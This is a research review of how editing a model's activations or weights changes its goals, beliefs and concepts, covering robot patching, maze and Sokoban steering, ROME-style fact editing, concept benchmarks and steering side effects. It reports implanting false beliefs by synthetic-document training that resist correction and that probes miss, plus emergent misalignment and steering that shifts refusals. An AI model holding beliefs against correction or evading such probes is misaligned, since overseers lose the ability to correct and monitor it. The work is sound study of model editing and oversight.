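*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. To patch the goal word, Perales Valdes and Garg ran the model on the same camera images with the other instruction, then copied its activations for that word into the original run. At layers 0 and 5, this redirected the robot in 10 of 10 runs in both bowl scenes. They then patched progressively later layers to find where the edit would stop working.

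When the two tasks differed in the object's location, as with the bowls, patching the goal word worked up to layer 6. When they differed in which object the robot should fetch, as with the groceries, it worked only up to layer 2. The limits were very similar for patching the whole instruction and for patching the goal word at every layer from a given point onwards. But patching the camera images' activations as well as the instruction's could still redirect the robot up to layer 13 in both kinds of scene.

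This suggests that the network first represents the target in the words and soon copies it to its representation of the image, perhaps by marking the right bowl, after which the words no longer matter much. The limit of layer 13 suggests that the action expert already has most of the information it needs by the last few layers. Location may stay editable for longer because working out which of two bowls is on the stove takes longer than matching "ketchup" to a bottle, but the experiment doesn't test this.

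The goal therefore has no single location in the network, and someone who edits the wrong place could change the concept there and wrongly believe they had changed the goal. If someone replaced "stove" with "cabinet" at layer 10, a probe on that word would presumably detect "cabinet", but the robot would still go to the stove, because the network had already passed on the original target.

One feature related to the stove was as active on the camera images as on the word "stove". Removing it from both lowered the robot's success at fetching the bowl from the stove to below 20 per cent, but left its success at fetching the bowl from the cabinet at 90 per cent. Removing it from only one had less effect. The robot still succeeded in 9 of 10 runs when the feature was removed only from the word, and in 6 of 10 when it was removed only from the images. The edit probably impaired the robot's ability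 to find the stove more than its understanding of the instruction, which would make this a loss of competence. Of the 40 features the researchers removed one at a time, only this one reduced success below 80 per cent.

### Supplying a goal where there is none

Grant and colleagues filled an empty role instead of replacing a goal. They swapped the instruction for a meaningless string of function words of the same length, so the robot had a scene with several possible tasks and no way to know which one to do. Then they added the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler. For π0.5 they used one direction for every word position, and for the other models a separate difference for each position. The table shows how often each of five robot models completed the chosen task, in per cent:

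| Model | Filler only | Filler plus edit | Real instruction | Filler plus random edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 8 | 75 | 93 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 52 | 92 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 2 | 56 | 96 | 3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 | 93 | 91 | 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20 | 27 | 100 | 20 |

The edit gave four of the five models a goal. When π0.5 received the difference for another task instead, it completed the chosen task in only 2 of 150 runs, so the content of the edit mattered. In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 but had failed at layers 9 and 13 in a pilot, which fits the depth limits for the goal word.

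Grant and colleagues interpret this result narrowly. They computed each edit from runs with the real instruction in the same scene, so the edit "restores a goal the policy already executes". The edit also had no competing instruction to override, unlike Perales Valdes and Garg's swap, which worked less consistently.

### Changing the movement but not the goal

Copying activations into the action expert gave a very different result. Grant and colleagues recorded the expert's activations at layers 16 and 17 while π0.5 did one task, then copied them in while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated runs, the arm followed the path of the recorded task more closely than that of the current task. This could easily be mistaken for a retargeted goal.

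They repeated the experiment with a physical robot arm, which did the recorded task in all 26 runs for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when they reversed the pair. Random edits of the same size made the arm do the recorded task once in 48 runs. Then they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The edited arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. It picked up the wrong block if one was there, and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing. Without the edit, the arm went to the object's new position.

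So the edited arm passed the test of random edits but failed the test of correction, even though the object was visible. The copied activations seem to have contained a path to a set of coordinates, so the arm was repeating a movement and had no goal about the object. In the physical runs, the researchers also reused the random noise from which the expert generates its movements, which may have made the repetition more exact.

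Other edits interrupt a task without changing its target. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, steered π0.5 with single features. One feature is normally active when the gripper is directly above an object it is about to grasp. When they strengthened it, the robot went to the right object and hovered there. When they strengthened a feature for carrying things, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way. In each case the robot still acted on the objects in its instruction. They also classified about 97 per cent of the features in the LIBERO-trained model as memorised from particular training episodes, so most single features may not correspond to a concept that a goal could be about.

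An edit can also change a robot's movement without directing it towards a particular goal. In an experiment in *ManipScope* (2026), replacing a robot model's representation of the near future with one from a run with a different goal changed the joint commands by 0.030 radians on average. But the commanded position shifted towards the other goal by only 0.56 millimetres relative to the original one, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 1.30 millimetres, so the experiment didn't establish that the goal had any influence.

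### Changing the plan

An agent may also change its route while keeping its goal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. Using probes, they found a plan in its memory. For each square, the plan represented whether the agent would step there again and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square and which way.

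They then built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. To make it take the long one, they added the probes' vectors to its memory of particular squares. They added the vector for "never" on the short route, and the vector for stepping there from the appropriate direction on the first square of the long route. When they edited the last of the agent's three layers, it solved the level by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time. In another 200 levels, they tried to make it push a box along a longer route, and this worked 80.6 per cent of the time. In the examples they show, the rest of the plan in the agent's memory also changed to fit the new route.

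The researchers counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle. In those cases, the agent kept its goal of getting every box onto a target but pursued it less efficiently. Someone who watched only the first few moves could have concluded that the agent had a different goal.

Random vectors of similar length produced the long route 27.8 per cent of the time in the first set of levels and 4.1 per cent in the second. The first figure is an average over five random sets with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked much better than others.

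### Goals learned in training

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that receives no instruction, so any goal it has comes from training. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, and more often when the cheese was close. Training had never separated the cheese from the corner, so it did not settle whether the agent's goal was about cheese or about a place.

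Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained network of this kind. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each roughly a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. When the researchers raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these 11 channels, the agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

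The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. The researchers removed the cheese and measured the average probability, per step, that the agent would follow the direct path to the chosen place. On 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese in the same place worked better, so by the test of competence the edited agent did worse than an unedited one with the same target. The network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

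Mini and colleagues describe this as retargeting the agent, but it may be closer to making the agent hallucinate. The channels normally track where the cheese is, so a false signal in them would make the agent act as if there were cheese at the chosen place, and its goal could still be about cheese. The agent couldn't discover the mistake by going there and finding nothing, because the researchers applied the edit at every step.

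Another of their experiments supports this reading. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the result the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations during a run made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, whereas reducing the agent's desire for cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. In all but a few of the mazes they show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

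Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version of it in which the agent could reach a higher point at the top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of going there, which would change the goal. It might also make the network represent the corner as easier to reach, which would be another change of belief. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent avoid the corner, so neither explanation is complete.

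### Places that resemble the goal

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a target place but no rewards. The target comes from outside, like an instruction, but the agent has to learn its own representation of every place. Let g be the target and ψ(s) the agent's representation of place s, a vector of length 1. The agent also learns a representation φ(s, a) of taking action a at s, and it prefers actions with a high φ(s, a)·ψ(g).

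Suppose training has made φ(s, a) match the average representation of the places the action leads to, with later places counting less. Then φ(s, a)·ψ(g) is the average resemblance between those places and the target. Bastankhah and colleagues show that the agent therefore behaves as if it received a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g) at every step, so it seeks places that it represents as similar to the target, whether or not they are near it.

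This could lead an agent astray. Suppose the target is five steps away, and an editor gives a spot two steps away the same representation. Everywhere else has a resemblance of 0, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Going to the target and staying there is worth 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + …, or about 5.9, while going to the edited spot and staying there is worth 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, or 8.1.

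Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in an environment with four rooms. They set the representation of a patch in one room to match the target's, and the agent visited that room much more often. Even when it reached the real target, it often detoured through the patch. When they instead gave every place in a room the representation −ψ(g), the opposite of the target's, the agent avoided that room and found other routes.

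They also moved partly trained agents closer to the target without editing any representations. The agents went to the nearest region that resembled the target, even when the path to the target was shorter. So an agent can make the same error without an edit.

Learning normally corrects such errors. When an agent visits places that don't contain the target, their representations become less similar to the target's, and the agent moves on. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore interpret the similarity as the agent's belief about where the target might be. On that interpretation, the patch gave the agent a false belief but did not change its goal. The belief persisted because the researchers had fixed the patch's representation, so the agent could not learn from its visits.

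A simplified version of the agent had its target's representation replaced with a random list of numbers that corresponded to no place. Its goal referred to nothing from the start, but the agent still searched, because it had a representation to compare places with, which the diamond agent lacked after the erasure. At first every place resembled the imaginary target, so the agent explored one room after another, and each room lost its resemblance once visited. Until the agent had ruled out every room, its behaviour would have looked much like that of an agent with a real but distant target.

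## Revising what a concept means to a model

Unlike the diamond agent, a language model can usually define the words in its instructions, so an engineer could try to change what "diamond" covers by changing the definition. If the model comes to define a diamond as any very hard stone, it should start counting the dealer's ceramic as a diamond. In most experiments so far, edited models have given the new definition but kept classifying things much as before. The editing methods in these experiments were designed to replace one fact with another, which is a simpler task.

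### Rewriting a stored fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes a fact a model has learned by editing one weight matrix. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact by running it on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in", then running it again with enough noise added to the subject's name that it no longer answered "Seattle". When they restored the original activations one at a time, the ones that brought the answer back were often in the middle layers, at the last word of the name.

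Each layer of a transformer contains a small network that works roughly like a lookup table. It turns the activations at "Space Needle" into a list of numbers k, called a key, and multiplies the key by a matrix W. The layer then adds the result, Wk, to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to London, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "London", and changes W so that k produces v*. The simplest way to do this is

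W' = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W' by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which is v*. For any other key m, the output changes by (v* − Wk) times (m·k)/(k·k). The output for a key at right angles to k doesn't change, and the output for a key where that fraction is 0.3 changes by 30 per cent as much as the output for k. ROME's actual formula also accounts for how keys usually vary, so that it disturbs other facts less. MEMIT, which the same group published in 2023, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

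This selectivity protects unrelated facts, but it can also leave related facts out of date. For example, a question about London's landmarks starts from "London", which has a different key, so the edit may not change the answer.

### Consequences that don't follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models also updated the facts that depend on an edit, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a brother of the singer Prince, the model's answers should also give Prince as a brother of Nicholas, and Nicholas as a brother of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). The model's answer about who Prince's mother was should not change.

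The scores cover only edits that worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method averaged between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the set of facts. The models did well when a question used another name for the same subject, which only required them to repeat the new answer. They did much worse on logical consequences, especially for popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. With ROME, GPT-J answered 54 per cent of the logical consequence questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

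When a model failed to give the right answer about a consequence of an edit, it usually hadn't kept the old belief. In a sample of 200 such failures after ROME edits to Meta's LLaMA, the model gave its original answer in 20.5 per cent. In 45 per cent it answered with something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. If an agent's goal depended on one of these facts, the edit would be more likely to leave the agent without an answer than to preserve its plans.

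Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on LLaMA. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so part of the problem was how ROME had stored the fact.

Newer methods try to spread an edit to the facts that depend on it. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out what else should change, *PropMEND* (2025) trains a second network to produce edits that spread to related facts, and *ConKE* (2024) adds more general concepts and new examples to the edit. In all three, spreading is something an engineer has to add. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) still describes the failure of edits to spread as the field's persistent finding, although the two studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024.

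### What a correct edit would be

It is often unclear what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list twelve difficulties with saying what a correct edit is. Suppose an edit makes a model treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. They could both be American, Canadian or some third nationality, and the edit doesn't determine which. An edit also usually comes without a source or evidence, so the model can't judge how much of its other knowledge to give up for it.

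Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to edit. The model learned from text by many authors who disagreed, and it may express different authors' beliefs in different contexts. An edit might then change only one of these sets of beliefs.

Hase and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial world with known probabilities, so they could calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit. In this world, for example, a person's university affected which jobs they were likely to have. In one case, changing Grace Stone Coates's university should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model always gave the new fact correctly. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a second question, the model got that question right only 1 per cent of the time. The researchers edited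 the model with a form of fine-tuning, so the problem isn't limited to ROME. They note that a larger model might do better.

### New definitions and old examples

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called ConceptEdit, the closest test of whether a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, follows its definition. The benchmark has 452 concepts and 8,767 examples of them, taken from the public database DBpedia. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. For instance, "military person" takes the definition of a jockey, "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing". In half of the tests the new definition comes from a related concept, and in the other half it comes from an unrelated one, such as a settlement.

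Wang and colleagues measured how accurately the edited model predicted each word of the new definition. They also measured *instance change*, which is whether the model stopped counting an old example as a member of the concept. Before the edit, the model might say that the American general Earle Wheeler belongs to the category "military person". If it applies the new definition after the edit, it should say that he doesn't. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 452, so the researchers seem to have tested one example per concept.

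These are the results for two of the four models when the new definition came from a related concept:

| Editing method | New definition, LLaMA-2 (%) | Instance change, LLaMA-2 (%) | New definition, Mistral (%) | Instance change, Mistral (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 | 96.5 | 10.6 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 30.8 | 95.2 | 16.8 |
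| Definition in the prompt | 89.2 | 3.8 | 90.2 | 0.4 |

For both models, fine-tuning worked best for changing the definition but worst for changing the verdicts. Predicting a definition word by word is easier than producing it, so Wang and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 write definitions freely and used GPT-4 to compare them with the old and new ones. After fine-tuning, 366 definitions were closer to the new one and 71 were closer to the old one, but the model's verdict changed on only three of 452 examples.

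The highest instance change in the study was 35.6 per cent, for MEMIT on LLaMA-2 with unrelated definitions. Part of that change could come from damage to the model rather than from the new definition. The researchers checked that definitions of other concepts stayed the same, but they report no random edits of equal size, so we can't tell how often such an edit would also have turned a "yes" into a "no".

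The edit changed what the model says about a concept, but the rule that determined its verdicts mostly stayed the same. Similarly, putting a new label reading "diamond: any hard stone" on the diamond agent would not stop its later stage from computing h·v. If the model's goal depended on its verdicts, the goal would survive the edit, and anyone who checked by asking the model for a definition would wrongly conclude that the goal had changed.

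One reason the low scores may not simply reflect incoherence is that a new definition can be understood in two ways. A model given the definition of a military person as someone who rides in horse races might treat the phrase as having a new meaning, so that General Wheeler no longer qualifies. Or it might treat the definition as a discovery about military people, like the discovery that atoms are divisible, so that Wheeler must have ridden in races. On the second reading, it is correct to answer that Wheeler is still a military person. Asking whether Wheeler was a jockey, or whether a famous jockey is a military person, would help distinguish these readings, but instance change only measures whether old examples leave the category.

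The other reason is that models also misapply concepts nobody has edited. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the ones in ConceptEdit are older, so current models may be better at applying definitions to examples.

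A later study of ROME on the same benchmark also found little instance change. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) edited LLaMA-2 many times in a row and found that both the edits and the model's general abilities got worse faster when editing concepts than when editing facts. After a long series of concept edits, what looks like a changed goal could therefore be mostly a loss of competence.

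### Moving a thing into a new category

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests edits that move things from one category to another without changing the categories themselves. For example, an edit that makes a cobra a kind of dog should also lead the model to answer that cobras bark and play fetch. The benchmark has 976 such edits, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments.

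After editing with ROME, LLaMA-2 gave the new category in 78 per cent of cases but chose the right answer for only 43 per cent of the properties that should have changed. With fine-tuning, it gave the new category in 98 per cent of cases but got only 23 per cent of the changed properties right, when random guessing would have given about 25 per cent. Prompting the model to imagine the change gave 100 and 47 per cent. Nineteen people given the same instruction got 86 per cent of the changed properties right, so the answers were reasonably clear to human readers.

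This kind of edit matters as much to a goal as a new definition does. If an agent had learned that the dealer's ceramic is a kind of diamond, it might put the ceramic in the vault while still expecting it to behave like ceramic. But an agent that chose stones by their properties might leave the ceramic on the ground.

Similar problems could arise with moral concepts. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits models' moral judgments and counts an edit as reliable if the new judgment becomes the model's most likely answer. A model could pass this test by calling an act wrong, but still recommend the act when asked about it in another way.

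### Applying a definition from the prompt

A more capable model might apply a new definition if asked. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) gave GPT-4 a definition of a concept and a short description of an object. Allen then asked the model to argue, from the definition alone, that the object belonged to the concept, and afterward to judge whether it did. The idea comes from Jennifer Nado's proposal that conceptual engineers should design procedures for deciding whether something falls under a concept.

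Allen used three definitions of "planet", one from a dictionary and two that the International Astronomical Union considered in August 2006. Allen also used three definitions of "woman", including Sally Haslanger's, which defines being a woman partly as being systematically subordinated because of perceived female bodily features. For each definition, GPT-4 classified 100 objects or people from Wikidata, half of them listed there under the concept. Its answers agreed with Wikidata in 96 to 98 of the 100 cases for each definition.

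Allen takes this as good performance, but the agreement is suspiciously similar across definitions that should give different results. The union's draft of 16 August allowed a planet to orbit any star. The version it adopted on 24 August requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so only eight bodies qualify. GPT-4 still accepted 49 of the 50 objects that Wikidata counts as planets, so at least 41 of those verdicts conflict with the requirement. Switching from the draft to the final version changed its verdict on one of 100 objects.

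The results for Haslanger's definition raise the same doubt. The prompt included an instruction to answer "negative" if there wasn't enough information, and a short encyclopedia summary rarely establishes that someone is systematically subordinated. GPT-4 still judged that 48 of the 50 women fit the definition. It probably relied largely on its existing understanding of "planet" and "woman", and used the definitions to justify the result.

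The written arguments also helped Allen identify a probable error in Wikidata. GPT-4 rejected an object listed there as a planet, pointing out that it was described as a brown dwarf. GPT-4 also mentioned that nothing in the description indicated that the object orbited the Sun, so it could apply that requirement, but it didn't do so consistently.

### Changing the typical example

A revision can also change which examples of a concept the model treats as typical without changing what the concept applies to. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir argue in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that removing social bias from a language model is a kind of conceptual engineering. In their view, a concept comes with *prototypes*, or typical examples, as well as a definition. When ChatGPT reads a sentence about a nurse and a doctor, it tends to take "she" to mean the nurse, even when this makes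 no sense in context. A female prototype of "nurse" is enough to cause this mistake, even if the model's definition of the word is correct.

Models can also exaggerate the biases in their data. Rudolph and colleagues describe a set of images in which cooking was 33 per cent more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on those images raised the difference to 68 per cent.

Conceptual engineering can be divided into three tasks, which are finding out what a concept is currently like, deciding what it should be like, and getting people to use the better version. Studying a model's outputs helps with the first task, and debiasing helps with the third. The second is a moral question that engineers can't avoid, because there is no neutral "unbiased" state for a method to aim at. Someone has to decide which associations are harmful and which are just accurate.

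Prototypes are closer to what this report calls a conception than to a definition. Changing the prototype of an engineer doesn't change who is an engineer, so an agent with the goal of shortlisting good engineers would keep its goal. Debiasing would correct its beliefs about who is likely to meet that goal. This would still change how it acts, especially when it knows little about a candidate, because that is when a prototype has the most influence. But if the agent's concept of a good engineer were resemblance to a prototype, the same edit would give it a new goal. Inspecting the shortlist wouldn't show whether the edit had changed the agent's beliefs or its goal, which is the same question raised by the diamond agent's old direction.

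### Concepts that disturb their neighbours

Continued training can also alter concepts that nobody meant to revise. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about real concepts such as "dog" under made-up names, so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew about the original names.

They then trained each concept together with 100 others that were either very similar to it, moderately similar or unrelated, and measured the average probability that the model gave to the right answers about it:

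| Model | Similar concepts | Moderately similar | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

Every model did worst when it learned similar concepts together. Training a model on several new kinds of imitation diamond would therefore be more likely to disturb its concept of diamond than training it on new kinds of boat. This is a problem for an agent that collects diamonds, because it most needs to tell diamonds apart from imitations.

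The concepts that the models learned most strongly tended to fade most when training moved on to another subject. But learning some kinds of knowledge helped the models learn others. For example, learning which concepts are subtypes of others improved later learning of synonyms and antonyms by about 64 per cent.

A lower probability for the right answer mainly indicates lost competence. Yao and colleagues' measure doesn't show which wrong answers became more likely, so it can't show whether a disturbed concept had started to cover neighbouring concepts.

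### How deeply an implanted belief takes hold

Training on many documents can change a model's belief more thoroughly than rewriting one matrix. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F: putting the claim in the prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit (a successor to ROME and MEMIT), and *synthetic document finetuning*. For the third, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

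Researchers gave the models tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The prompted and document-trained models usually acted on the false belief. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one part of the claim without producing a coherent set of beliefs.

The researchers next challenged the beliefs by telling the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue with each model for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the belief, while document-trained models mostly kept it, and some of these tried to persuade the second model. In a separate experiment with six claims, letting the reasoning model Qwen3-32B think longer made no consistent difference.

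This is a problem for the correction test, which assumes that a mistaken agent will change its behaviour once someone informs it. If documents had taught an agent that cut glass is a kind of diamond, it might dismiss the dealer's certificate and keep storing glass, just as an agent that wanted glass would. An experimenter could test for the belief another way, such as by asking the agent to estimate what the vault's contents would sell for. An agent that believed the glass was diamond should give a much higher figure than one that wanted glass.

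The method worked less well for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The models in ConceptEdit did the opposite, stating a new definition without applying it. Even after thorough training, a model might therefore use a new definition in only some contexts if it contradicts much of what the model has learned, as many of ConceptEdit's definitions do.

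Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. If an edit implanted a plausible false belief on which a goal depended, a probe of this kind might not detect it.

### Old names for birds

Fine-tuning can also change what a word refers to even when the training never mentions that word. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to give obsolete names for birds. The model then often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The experiment is related to work on *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

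The definition of "recent" probably didn't change. The word applies to things from shortly before the time of speaking, so it covers the telegraph for a speaker in the 1840s but not for one in 2025. With the birds, nobody had edited the definition, but the model applied it as if speaking at a different date. The extension therefore changed, unlike with ConceptEdit, where the stated definition changed and the extension mostly didn't.

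The model may have acquired a false belief about the date. Or, in line with Hase and colleagues' point about characters, it may have been writing as a nineteenth-century author would, because such an author would use those names. In that case "recent" might refer to what was recent for the author, and the model could still represent the real date somewhere. An externalist could add that a user who asks in 2025 about recent inventions means recent in 2025, whatever the model takes the date to be, so the answer about the telegraph is wrong.

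An agent with the same training, told to buy recent maps of a city, might look for maps from the 1830s. Asking it to define "recent" wouldn't reveal the problem, but telling it today's date might. If it then bought modern maps, the cause was probably a false belief about the date. If it accepted the date and still bought old maps, the training would have changed more than that belief.

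## Edits that change behaviour nobody meant to change

Teaching a model old names for birds also changed its answers about inventions, even though the new training data didn't include any. Steering has similar side effects, although it doesn't change the weights. A model that becomes wordier or more compliant after an edit may still have goals about the same things as before. To judge whether it does, we first need to know what else the edit changed.

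### Steering one behaviour and scoring 67

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours and measured how steering one affects the rest. The behaviours include giving examples, showing empathy, adding security checks to code and refusing risky requests. They used three fairly small models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and used the average difference in activations as the steering direction. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

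They applied each direction at five strengths to 96 prompts, which ranged from "Book me a flight" to complaints from angry customers and borderline questions about computer security. They collected four answers per prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

To estimate how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt. Its slope is

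Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the score for behaviour j. The average slope over all the prompts is one entry in a table of cross-effects. Suppose strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The slope is 1.7/10, or 0.17, and multiplying it by the width of the range, which is 4, gives a total effect of 0.68 points. The range differs between directions because the researchers steered each one only as far as they could without making the text degenerate. They counted an effect as real if the slopes differed reliably from zero across prompts, after correcting for the thousands of entries they were testing.

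By this standard, steering had a side effect in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. Steering each behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model offer more unsolicited suggestions. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

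### Longer answers to the same questions

One pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variance in each model's table. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increased together while brief answers and punchy writing decreased, or the reverse. The judge wasn't simply giving long answers higher scores for everything. In unsteered answers, the strongest shared pattern explained only about 9 to 10 per cent of the variance, and answer length explained at most 19 per cent of the cross-effects.

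Most of this looks like a change of tendency. One of the prompts supplies a passage about tardigrades and asks how long they are and how they survive drying out. A model that adds an analogy and some practice questions is still answering the user's questions about tardigrades, even if the user wanted one sentence and got four paragraphs.

About half of the individual effects stayed largely the same when the researchers removed the main pattern. Effects on safety behaviours were mostly separate from this pattern in the Gemma models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, steering that changed how much the model elaborated also tended to change how strictly it refused. An engineer who steered that model only to get fuller answers could therefore also change which requests it refuses.

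### Effects that run in opposite directions

Engineers often try to predict side effects from the *cosine similarity* of two directions (their dot product when both have length 1), expecting similar directions to have similar effects. But in Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes caveats, whereas a model steered towards caveats gives them instead of an answer. Among the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent.

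Any symmetric similarity score gives the same forecast for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. If one effect is positive and the other negative, the forecast has the wrong sign for at least one of them.

The two effects can differ. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, where thoroughness equals x − 0.5y and disclosure of uncertainty equals 0.5x + y. Steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0), which raises thoroughness by 1 but also raises disclosure by 0.5. Steering towards disclosure adds (0, 1), which raises disclosure by 1 but lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Each direction affects the other behaviour even though the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0. The diamond agent had a similar mismatch, since averaging its activations gave the direction (1, 0) but its later stage read (0.8, 0.6).

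Symmetry is only part of the problem with these scores. A symmetric score could still predict the sign of 87 to 91 per cent of these effects correctly, by getting one sign right in every opposite-signed pair and both right in all the others. But cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in the cross-effects, and the best variant explained 23 per cent. Directions more similar to the refusal direction also did not increase refusals more, so an engineer can't assume that a direction at right angles to refusal will leave refusals unchanged.

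### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently:

forecast effect of i on j = (Wv_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering direction for behaviour i, and r_j is a probe that predicts the judge's score for behaviour j from activations a few layers later. The matrix W estimates what the added direction becomes by the time it reaches those layers. The researchers fitted W and the probes to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, so the method needs no steering experiments. In the example with x and y, if W changes nothing, the probes are (1, −0.5) for thoroughness and (0.5, 1) for disclosure, and the formula gives the correct effects of 0.5 and −0.5.

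The method flagged the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects. It predicted the sign correctly in 68, 78 and 71 per cent of them in the three models, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66, 75 and 67 per cent of the cases it flagged, and the differences between the two methods were within sampling error. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking which behaviours a new steering direction will increase or decrease most. It can also make forecasts for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

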